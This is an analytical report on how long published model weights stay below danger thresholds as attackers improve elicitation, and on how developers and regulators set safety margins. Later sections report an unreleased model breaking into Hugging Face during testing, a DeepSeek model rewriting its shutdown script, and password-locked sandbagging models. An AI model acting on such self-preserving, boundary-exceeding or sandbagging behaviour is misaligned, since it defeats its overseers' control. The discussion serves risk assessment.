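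Success rates from attacks on data don't carry over to models either, so a developer needs other evidence of how close a model's abilities are to the threshold at release, and how far and how quickly they will rise afterward. A model just below the threshold may cross it within months, while one far below may never cross it, even if attackers keep improving.

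## A numerical model of what attackers gain over time

How long a published model stays below a danger threshold depends on how far below the threshold it starts and how quickly attackers improve it. Nobody has measured most of the inputs for a dangerous ability, so many of the numbers here are invented, but simple arithmetic with them shows which assumptions change the answer.

### The condition for staying below the threshold

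Let M be the ability that testers measured, T the capability threshold, and G(t) the gain available to the best attacker t years after release. All three need a common unit, and training compute can provide one. M is then the logarithm, to base 10, of the training compute that would produce the measured ability, and T is the same for the threshold. G(t) is the logarithm of the attacker's compute-equivalent gain. The model stays below the threshold until year H if

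T − M ≥ G(H).

Attackers don't lose methods they already have, so G never falls, and checking the condition at year H covers all the earlier years too.

G includes only what attackers add to the testers' own result. If a developer trains its model well and tests it with good tools, M is higher and G is smaller, as METR's experiment with GPT-4 suggests.

### Gains that grow and gains that level off

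Suppose a model tests at a tenth of the threshold's effective compute, so that reaching the threshold by training alone would take ten times the training compute. T − M is then 1. Attackers immediately apply known enhancements worth a factor of 5. Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed exceeded that factor. This closes 0.70 of the gap and leaves 0.30, which is a factor of 2. If the gain then grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, a rate invented for this example, attackers close the remaining gap in log 2 / log 1.5, or about 1.7 years.

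If the known enhancements provide a 20-fold gain, as some in the survey did, the model is over the threshold on the day of its release. If gains level off at 5-fold, the model never crosses the threshold.

A levelling-off in the attackers' gain protects the model only if the ceiling is lower than the gap. Suppose the gain follows G(t) = L^(1 − e^(−t)), where L is the ceiling and t is in years. With a ceiling of 5, the gain is a factor of 2.8 after one year and 4.0 after two, and it never reaches the gap of 10. With a ceiling of 20, it reaches 10 after about a year and a half.

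The table gives the number of years until the model in the example crosses the threshold if gains keep growing.

| Gain at release | Growth of 1.2 times a year | 1.5 times | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Factor of 5 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Factor of 8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Factor of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Attempts to estimate the growth rate

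In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. They tried to estimate how much a model released in one year would gain from enhancements developed in later years, because this determines the risk from published or stolen weights.

They listed 19 enhancements published between 2020 and 2023, most of them from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, and guessed what each would be worth on an average task. For example, they reduced the gain from a web-browsing tool from 20 on question answering to 8 overall. They sorted the enhancements into five categories, such as tools and scaffolds, and estimated a total gain for each. To combine the categories, they used the formula

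total gain = C₁ × C₂^c × C₃^(c²) × C₄^(c³) × C₅^(c⁴),

where C₁ is the largest category's gain, C₂ the next largest, and so on. The constant c, between 0 and 1, allows for overlap. They chose 0.6. Two categories worth 20 and 10 would then give 20 × 10^0.6, or about 80, where simple multiplication would give 200.

Their category totals for late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With c = 0.6, the formula combines these into a total gain of about 45,000 over a model with no enhancements, with an estimated growth rate of tenfold a year. With c = 0.3, the total is about 1,200 and the estimated growth rate is fourfold a year. With c = 0.8, they are 2.4 million and fortyfold. At those rates, the remaining factor of 2 in the worked example would last between two and six months.

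Lifland and his co-authors cautioned against taking the tenfold figure too seriously. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that forecasting these gains would require experiments. Researchers tend to publish results on the tasks where their method works best, and they used increasing amounts of computation on enhancements over the period. Both make growth look faster than it would be for an attacker with a fixed budget. The gains also came from many different models, and returns on a single old model would probably diminish.

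They doubt, for instance, that any enhancement could make GPT-2, a 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If they are right, GPT-2's gain on that task is capped below 10,000, so the total of 45,000 from their formula can't hold for every model and task.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) implies a slower rate. It estimates that effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold with post-training enhancements included, so the enhancements contribute about threefold a year. The paper's comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4 implies a similar or lower rate. Over about four years, effective training compute grew by a factor of 100,000 to a million, or about ten million with enhancements, so the enhancements contributed a factor of 10 to 100, or 1.8 to 3.2 times a year. But these figures describe the newest enhancements on the newest models,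 and an old model may not benefit as much.

The best evidence on whether gains level off comes from thousands of open-weight models on public leaderboards. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) grouped models by the compute used to train their base model, before any fine-tuning. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded at each level of compute. They checked how many models from the next period, usually three months, exceeded that score.

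On four of the tests, which cover knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, between 0% and 4% of later models exceeded the line, close to the expected 2%. On hard maths problems, later models kept exceeding it. The researchers also tested about 2,400 other models released up to March 2026. The old lines remained accurate except in maths, where the improvement was mainly among models trained with the most compute.

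This suggests that some abilities level off while others keep growing. The evidence is indirect for any one set of weights, because a later model trained with the same compute may be built on a better base model. Some of the progress in maths may have come from better base models, and nobody could add that part to weights already released. On the other hand, the leaderboard's fixed testing procedure leaves out better scaffolds, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training recipe could raise the line. None of the six tests measures a dangerous ability.

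### Sudden breaks

De-identified datasets mostly failed in a different way, when a single attack succeeded on a release that had looked safe. The equivalent for a model is a discovery large enough to use up the whole remaining gap at once. A hazard rate describes this risk. It is the yearly rate at which a release breaks, given that it has not broken already. If the hazard at time s is h(s), then

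P(break by year t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The table compares two invented hazards, one constant at 2% a year and one that starts at 2% a year and grows continuously at a rate of 0.3 a year. The integral of the growing hazard over ten years is (0.02/0.3) × (e³ − 1), or about 1.27.

| Years since release | Chance of a break, constant hazard | Chance of a break, growing hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
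| 3 | 6% | 9% |
| 5 | 10% | 21% |
| 10 | 18% | 72% |

The two are hard to tell apart in the first three years, so a quiet start gives little reassurance about the tenth year, when the growing hazard has reached 40% a year. The hazard could grow because computation gets cheaper and more people make attempts. Gradual gains can also raise it by narrowing the gap to the threshold, so that a smaller discovery is enough to cross it.

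The average hazard across many releases can also fall. Suppose a fifth of releases are weak, with a hazard of 1 a year, and the rest have a hazard of 0.01, so the average at release is 0.21. After three years, weak releases make up only about 1% of those still unbroken, and the average hazard has dropped to 0.02, although no individual release has become safer. The famous data releases, several of which broke within months, would fit this pattern, but they are not a representative sample.

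The two kinds of gain can occur together. Even if ordinary gains level off at a factor of 5, a constant 2% annual hazard gives the model in the worked example an 18% chance of crossing the threshold within ten years.

### Many attempts

The best result also depends on how many people try, but the model so far takes the best attacker as given. If attempts are independent and their results follow a normal distribution, the expected best result is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 attempts, 3.2 for 1,000, and 4.9 for a million.

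In the worked example, suppose attackers gain a factor of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.6. The best of ten attackers can then expect to do about twice as well as the average (10^(1.5 × 0.2) ≈ 2), which closes the remaining gap without any new method.

These figures depend heavily on how common extreme results are. The table therefore also includes an exponential distribution, in which very good results are still rare but much more common than under the normal curve.

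| Independent attempts | Expected best, normal distribution | Expected best, exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 13.4 |

Both columns are in standard deviations above the mean. It is hard to tell from ten attempts which distribution is right, but the two distributions give very different values for a million attempts.

Zhang and colleagues report that one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, scored 48% on the hard maths test, while the next best scored 8%. They warn that such spikes can come from leaked test questions, which is partly why they measure the top 2% instead of the maximum. A developer worried about attackers still can't dismiss every outlier, because an attacker needs only one real improvement of that size.

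Real attempts are correlated because attackers read the same papers, use the same tools and train on the same public data. If the correlation between any two results is ρ, the best result's expected lead over the mean is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, a thousand attempts give the same lead as about a dozen independent ones. OpenAI allowed for a similar effect in its estimate of 367 attempts for gpt-oss.

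Copying can also help attackers in a way the formula omits, because publishing a better method raises the mean. Correlated attempts may therefore all fail for years until someone has a particular idea, then succeed in large numbers soon afterward.

### When every test fails

If testers make 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 straight failures is 0.99^300, or about 5%, which is the usual threshold for ruling out a rate. More generally, after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. At a success rate of 1%, attackers who make 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times.

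Even a rate of one in 10,000 would give those attackers a 63% chance of at least one success. Testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row to rule that rate out. Repeating ten tasks thirty times each gives weaker evidence than trying 300 different tasks, since the ten may all be unusually hard.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a few attempts can miss, using 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Across the five models, the number of requests that got a harmful answer rose by a factor of 6 to 60. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could also change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders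 of magnitude.

The experiment measured willingness to comply, and an attacker with the weights would simply remove the refusals. But the same arithmetic applies to a skill a model shows only occasionally, provided the attacker can recognise a success.

### A test of extrapolating from few attempts to many

Developers can try to forecast rare events from a smaller set of test queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues tested how well this works in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be tiny but above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

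The method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of their rarity. As a result, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. The line predicts 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, which are chances of 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could therefore foresee a noticeable risk from a test in which the behaviour never occurred.

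The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes much less computation than collecting many answers and judging them. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability.

They also compared their method with fitting a normal curve to all the scores. Across the settings they tried, the normal curve underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Their method uses only the most dangerous queries, while the normal curve mostly reflects typical ones. A normal distribution fitted to ordinary attempts may therefore be unreliable for the best-of-many calculation.

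A later test by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, was less favourable. They used real user prompts that had been marked as toxic and measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

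The paper attributes the forecast's errors to three sources. Random noise in the few highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. A curve in the true relationship can make it too high or too low. The forecast can also be far too low if the larger set contains a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. If one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real prompts will include about a hundred.

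The third problem is the most serious for published weights, because a test at release cannot include attack methods developed later. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test and real use draw on the same kinds of queries, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Their results support forecasting from few attempts to many with the same method, but they did not test forecasts of what better methods will achieve.

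Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that forecasts about it become accurate. This could help with a hosted model, but people who download the weights can fine-tune them again.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method of simulating a model's deployment is also less precise for rarer events.

### Which inputs matter most

In the worked example, the gain available at release matters more than anything that happens later. Raising it from 5 to 20 changes the answer from 1.7 years to zero, and the answer is then zero at any growth rate. An error in M has the same effect, because if the testers underestimated the model by a factor of 2, the remaining gap never existed.

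Errors of that size are plausible. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Starace reports that its figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified were 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. The 29-point difference is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 8 if each doubling of compute adds 10 points, or by about 57 if each doubling adds 5.

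The error may also grow with newer models, because they gain more from large token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that scores on several tests, including FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, kept rising as token budgets increased well beyond the usual limits.

The size of the starting gap matters most, followed by whether gains level off below it. An unsure developer can weight the possibilities. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that known enhancements are already worth a factor of 20, a 30% chance that they are worth 5 and grow by a factor of 1.5 each year, and a 50% chance that they level off at 5, and assumes a constant 2% hazard of a sudden break each year. The chance that the model crosses the threshold is then 22% within one year, 53% within three and 59% within ten. Most of the risk comes in the first three years, and nearly all of it comes from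 uncertainty about G.

Developers could publish their assumptions about G, but outsiders have found at least one framework too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25% on how it accounts for post-training enhancements. The developer had written that its assessments include uncertainty about these enhancements, but not how large the uncertainty was or what safety buffer it used. The review suggests forecasting the rate of progress to justify such assumptions.

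### What would prove each version wrong

Each version of the model makes predictions that researchers could check on weights already released.

| Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Gains level off at a factor of 5 | One confirmed result on the same weights worth clearly more than 5 |
| Gains grow by 1.5 times a year | Three years of retests with the best current methods and little improvement, when the assumption predicts a factor of 3.4 |
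| The hazard stays at 2% a year | Far more than 4 breaks among 20 comparable releases in ten years |
| The hazard starts at 2% and grows at a rate of 0.3 a year | Far fewer than 14 breaks among the same 20 releases |
| Results follow a normal distribution | Confirmed results many standard deviations above the mean, more often than the normal curve allows |

The hazard assumptions would take longest to test because both imply only one or two breaks among 20 releases after three years. Undiscovered or secret breaks would also make the hazard look lower than it is.

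It is easier to disprove that attackers' gains level off than to confirm it, because one good result refutes it, while a series of failures may mean only that nobody has tried the right method. The repeat measurements on gpt-oss and the old Llama models support different conclusions.

Lifland and his co-authors proposed experiments that would give a direct answer by keeping a base model fixed, applying many combinations of enhancements from different years, and measuring each combination on the same tests. Much of the code is already public. They also recommended reporting the scores and relying less on compute-equivalent gains. For a dangerous ability, researchers could then compare the scores directly with the threshold, without guessing how much training compute would reach it.

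## Setting safety margins for later attacks

A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between a model's measured ability and the level it considers dangerous. If the developer considers a test score of 54% dangerous and requires a margin of 10 points, it treats any model that scores above 44% as dangerous. The margin has to allow for measurement errors, existing methods that the testers did not try, and methods that nobody has invented yet.

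### What a margin has to cover

Measurement error alone can use up most of a margin. The best GPT-5.6 model scored 43.5% on OpenAI's faulty-protocol test, 10.5 points below the warning threshold of 54%. The test has 108 questions. If these are a random sample of such problems and each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

√(0.435 × 0.565 / 108) ≈ 4.8 percentage points.

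At the usual 95% confidence level, the model's score on all problems of this kind could then be as high as about 51%, which leaves less than 3 points of margin for everything else. A poor scaffold can easily lower a model's score by more than that. Using four times as many questions would halve the standard error.

Even careful developers can leave existing methods out of their tests. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing under its own safety policy and found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

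More work can reduce both of these errors. The only way to allow for methods that do not exist yet is to test against a stronger attacker than testers expect. Shah and colleagues describe a version of this for testing safeguards at Google DeepMind. Because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the company's testers, the testers get extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

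*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach for testing whether an attacker could extract personal data from a dataset or a model. It warns that the resulting margin covers an attacker with more information or resources, but may not cover one with a better attack.

### How long the margin has to last

The provider of a hosted model can still respond to new attack methods, so its safety margin only has to last until the next test. If a developer publishes the weights, the margin has to last for as long as the model could still do harm.

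The table compares example safety margins under two growth rates for the gains from later methods. Margins are measured in training compute, as in the numerical model of attackers' gains, so a margin of 10 means that the model must test at no more than a tenth of the threshold's effective compute. The example also includes a factor of 1.5 for measurement error and a factor of 2 for methods the testers skipped. The growth rates and both factors are invented.

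| Period the margin has to cover | Total margin if gains grow 1.5 times a year | Total margin if gains grow 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 5 years | 23 | 729 |
| 10 years | 173 | About 177,000 |

Uncertainty about later methods matters much more for published weights than for the hosted model. A wrong guess about the growth rate changes the hosted model's required margin by less than half, but it changes the margin for weights that have to stay safe for five years by a factor of 32. If later gains level off at a factor of 2, a margin of 6 is enough for any period.

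Multiplying the factors assumes that the gains do not overlap. In the trip-planning experiment, the gains did overlap, because a better scaffold added nothing to one of the fine-tuned models. The true requirement may therefore be somewhat lower.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Some developers used to publish the size of their safety margins. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a buffer of six times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods). It required the company to test its models again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods. A model that had just passed could therefore undergo a fourfold increase in effective compute before the next test and still have a margin of 1.5 times for better elicitation.

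A factor of 1.5 is a reasonable allowance for three months, but at the slower growth rate in the table, attackers would use it up in a year. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a similar schedule, with the aim of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. These schedules set how often a company should test models it still controls, and testing more often does not help once the weights are public.

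Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, along with a rule that testers should spend 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise size of a buffer confidently. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal at the time but thought that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

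The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy asked testers to match the effort of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further research would affect the results. The current version, in force since July 2026, has no numerical margin. It commits Anthropic to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also recommends that all leading developers make a "strong argument" that using or stealing a model won't make people much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Regular reports suit a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, but they would be little help after the weights were stolen.

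### What other developers commit to

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers should try to extract as much from a model as the expected attacker could, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. Releasing the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment, even if the model has not changed.

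OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound, as in the GPT-5.6 card. It says it accounts for this uncertainty in its assessments, watches for new techniques and retests when necessary, but it doesn't say how large a margin it adds for future techniques. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, objects that a developer can conclude a model is safe only from an upper bound on its capabilities. A margin is supposed to turn the lower bound into an upper bound, but outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's does without knowing its size.

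In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets legal requirements in Europe and California. In it, the company says it applies "appropriate safety margins", again without giving a number. Its one example is that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence but could not rule this out. OpenAI also promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A new elicitation method would be one such condition for published weights, although OpenAI could do little about it after release.

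OpenAI applied this rule to its Astra model in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest level for hacking ability. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. OpenAI was right to act before it was certain, and it had 25 days to gather evidence because it had not yet released the model.

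OpenAI announced on 18 August that it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after another of its unreleased models broke into the hosting site Hugging Face during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do.

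Google DeepMind and Meta also rely partly on what they learn after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by SaferAI, quotes Google DeepMind as saying it may update its safety arguments and protections after monitoring a model in use. Meta said it would observe released models to judge whether its protections were adequate. It also recognised that money might become less of an obstacle to misuse over time, which is one reason to set a safety margin. Neither company can monitor what people do with a downloaded copy in private.

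SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Its results suggest that few companies plan for later attackers:

- Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on whether they account for improvements such as fine-tuning and scaffolds. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Microsoft had promised to test again at least every six months to take account of such improvements.
- Five scored zero on whether they explain how their elicitation matches what attackers could do. OpenAI scored 90%.
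- Ten scored 10% or less on whether they track outside changes that raise the risk, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it promises. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, which removed some details that had raised the company's score.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring this kind of margin. Companies with the most powerful models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define risk levels and add a safety margin that allows for tests that draw too little out of a model and for improvements in its abilities after the assessment. Each company decides how large the margin should be. Its testers must also elicit at least as much from the model as the relevant attackers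 realistically could.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to publish a safety framework. Neither law sets a minimum safety margin. Under SB 53, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

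Fining companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves may even discourage them from stating a number, because a regulator can check whether a company kept to a sixfold buffer but would struggle to prove that a margin was not "appropriate". Following the legal text also doesn't guarantee safety. METR (2025) published an example framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

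### How privacy regulators deal with later attacks

Privacy regulators have had to decide what publishers must do for people whose data may become easier to identify. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation. The draft covers AI models as well as datasets, but it addresses only the risk that they reveal personal data.

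Brännvall and colleagues explain that the draft treats data as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. Assessors must consider reasonably foreseeable technological developments. The board also recommends safety margins when an assessor has judged the data safe for particular recipients, because those recipients may become more capable. If the likelihood later becomes significant, the data counts as personal again.

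This change of status restores legal duties, but the released copies remain in circulation. Brännvall and colleagues point out that periodic reassessment can't correct a release that nobody can withdraw, so every protection has to be in place beforehand. They find it unclear how the board expects publishers to allow for attacks that are not yet known.

US health privacy law sets no expiry date for a statistical expert's approval of a data release, but the US health department's guidance notes that some experts add one. They estimate how computing power and outside data will change, then choose a period over which the data should stay protected. When the period ends, an expert has to consider whether any further releases need stronger protection.

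An expiry date therefore works well for a hospital that sends a researcher a new file every month. It has no effect on a file that is already public, except to record how far ahead the expert was willing to look. Such a record would still be useful for AI models. If a developer that publishes weights stated how many years its safety margin is meant to last, others could check that assumption while there was still time to prepare.

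### Detection limits

A safety margin starts from a test result, so even a wide margin gives little assurance if the test was too weak to detect the danger. Brännvall and colleagues argue that testers should treat a failed attack as a measurement and report its detection limit, the smallest problem the test could reliably have found.

One example is a test for whether a model reveals whose records it was trained on. The test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, so among 1,000 training records it should produce about one flag by chance. Suppose the testers treat four or more flags as evidence of a leak, which chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. If the model really exposes two people and the test flags both, the testers will see fewer than four flags about 74% of the time. They would then probably report that they had found no evidence of a leak, although two people were at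 risk.

Testers also need to know whether a method's results tend to be too high or too low (its bias) and how uncertain those results are. Other fields already require this. Under EU rules, makers of medical laboratory tests must establish how small an amount their tests can detect, and banks have independent reviewers validate their risk models.

Testers can measure these properties by trying the method on cases where the answer is known. For example, the developers of a privacy tool called Anonymeter put leaks into artificial data and checked that the measured risk rose accordingly. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate their methods this way before anyone relies on the results. They also want the people who run the test to be sufficiently independent of those who decide on the release.

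### Checking elicitation on models with a known ability

Testers of dangerous abilities could validate their methods in the same way. They would need a model with a known ability that does not appear in ordinary use. They could make one by training a capable model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. A second team, without the password, would then try to recover the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in 2024 and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover the ability fully.

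Suppose ten such models average 60% on a laboratory test with the password, and the second team gets an average of 48% without it. The team's method then has a bias of −12 points. If it falls about as far short on a new model that scores 45%, the model's real ability is about 57%. A developer with a safety threshold of 54% would think the model was 9 points below the threshold when it was about 3 points above.

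The team could also find its detection limit by repeating the exercise with weaker hidden abilities. If the team reliably finds an ability worth 40% but usually misses one worth 20%, finding nothing in a new model does not rule out an ability worth 20%.

Published results can serve the same purpose without special training. For example, OpenAI's published score for gpt-oss on software bugs was much higher than the outside testers' score, a sign that the testers' scaffold, not the model, was the problem.

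These checks mainly address methods that the testers skipped or used badly. Recovering a deliberately hidden ability may also be easier than developing one that needs new tools or further training. To check the allowance for later methods, researchers would have to use older models. They could take a model from 2023, estimate a margin using only what was known then, and see whether it covers the best result anyone can get from the same weights today. If margins chosen this way had been wide enough for only 12 of 20 old models, developers would know that they needed wider ones.

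### Whether a wide margin would block every release

Even a wide safety margin would leave developers with models to publish, because training compute grows so fast. In the table, a margin of 23 rules out any model above 4% of the threshold's effective compute. But at tenfold growth a year, the low end of the estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a factor of 23 is about 16 months of progress, and even a factor of 729 is less than three years. A developer whose newest model had just reached the threshold could still publish models like those it made one to three years earlier.

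The objection is partly right for the strongest models. OpenAI already treats GPT-5.6 as having reached its "High" level in biology, so a five-year margin would also rule out publishing somewhat weaker models. Companies and researchers who need strong models on their own machines would lose a lot. But a margin applies to each danger separately, so a developer could still publish a very good programming or translation model if it was weak enough in biology and hacking.

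Better testing also reduces the required margin. If more test questions reduced the factor for measurement error from 1.5 to 1.2, and more thorough elicitation reduced the factor for skipped methods from 2 to 1.2, the five-year margin in the example would fall from 23 to 11. A developer that wants to publish stronger models therefore has a reason to pay for better tests.

Anthropic said it dropped its buffer because nobody can yet justify a precise number. That is a fair argument against giving a precise number, but a weaker one against publishing a rough range and the assumptions behind it. Every developer that releases the weights of a model below a threshold accepts some margin, even if it hasn't worked out the size. OpenAI accepted one for gpt-oss but did not publish the thresholds that would reveal its size.

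Also, a safety margin may not need to last as long as the weights do, because an old model matters less once newer public models can do the same things.

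## Deciding whether to publish weights

After testing a model, a developer can use several rules to decide whether to publish its weights. It can consider what the model adds to those already available for download, refuse to publish anything above a fixed level of danger, or keep the weights private unless it can justify publishing them. These rules can lead to different decisions about the same model, and later attacks affect each rule differently.

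### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater when the weights are public than when they are private, greater than the risk from smaller models or other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. Instructions that anyone can find with a search engine would therefore add no marginal risk. The agency chose this approach so that open models would not face stricter rules than equally risky alternatives. It also warned that one unsafe model in circulation does not make it wise to publish another.

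Comparing a new model with the best open one can give the right ratio even when testing underestimates both. Suppose the new model tests at 1.5 times the effective compute of the open one, and a later scaffold improves both by a factor of 5. The new model is still 1.5 times as strong. But the comparison understates the new model's lead if that model gains more from later improvements, as AISI found newer models did with large token budgets. If the new model gains a factor of 8 and the open one a factor of 4, the ratio grows from 1.5 to 3.

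The comparison is also misleading when a developer tests its own model more thoroughly than the others, and developers have little reason to spend as much on attacking rivals' models as on their own. OpenAI, for example, maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the models it compared it with. Unequal testing can exaggerate the danger a release adds, which is safer than understating it, but it also hides how dangerous the existing models may be. If a new model scores 50% after extensive fine-tuning and an older one scores 40% with simple prompts, the older one might reach 49% with the same effort. The release would then add only one point, but nobody would have known that a nearly as dangerous model had already been public for months.

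OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss raised the objection that a series of releases can each add little and still end at a dangerous level. Suppose the best open model now tests at a hundredth of the danger threshold, measured in effective compute, and developers may publish any model with up to 1.5 times the effective compute of the best open one. If each release goes to that limit, the twelfth crosses the threshold. If attackers can also immediately multiply every model's effective compute by 5, the eighth release is enough, which takes 16 months at one release every two months.

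Different companies usually take these steps, so no single company is responsible for their combined effect. One careless company can also raise the baseline for everyone else, which makes later releases look like smaller steps. Developers could prevent this by measuring every release against the same old model, but that would amount to setting an absolute limit.

### A limit that does not move

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that combines a comparison with an absolute limit. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes how the company sorts unreleased models into three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives more detail on the conditions for publishing weights.

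| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of the model against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and an assessment showing a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

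Red lines stay fixed when other companies publish stronger models, so a series of small advances cannot shift them. A model's tier, however, depends on what others have already published. If a rival publishes a very capable model, an unchanged DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1, where it no longer needs the red-line analysis. If the rival's model was already over a red line, DeepSeek's could be too.

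DeepSeek makes separate decisions about hosting a model and publishing its weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) explains that the company will test every model it plans to publish without the filters on its servers, because those filters do not come with the weights. ChinaTechNews reports that in tests by the consultancy Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. Switching off the filters is still a weaker test than malicious fine-tuning, which can also remove the model's trained refusals and add skills.

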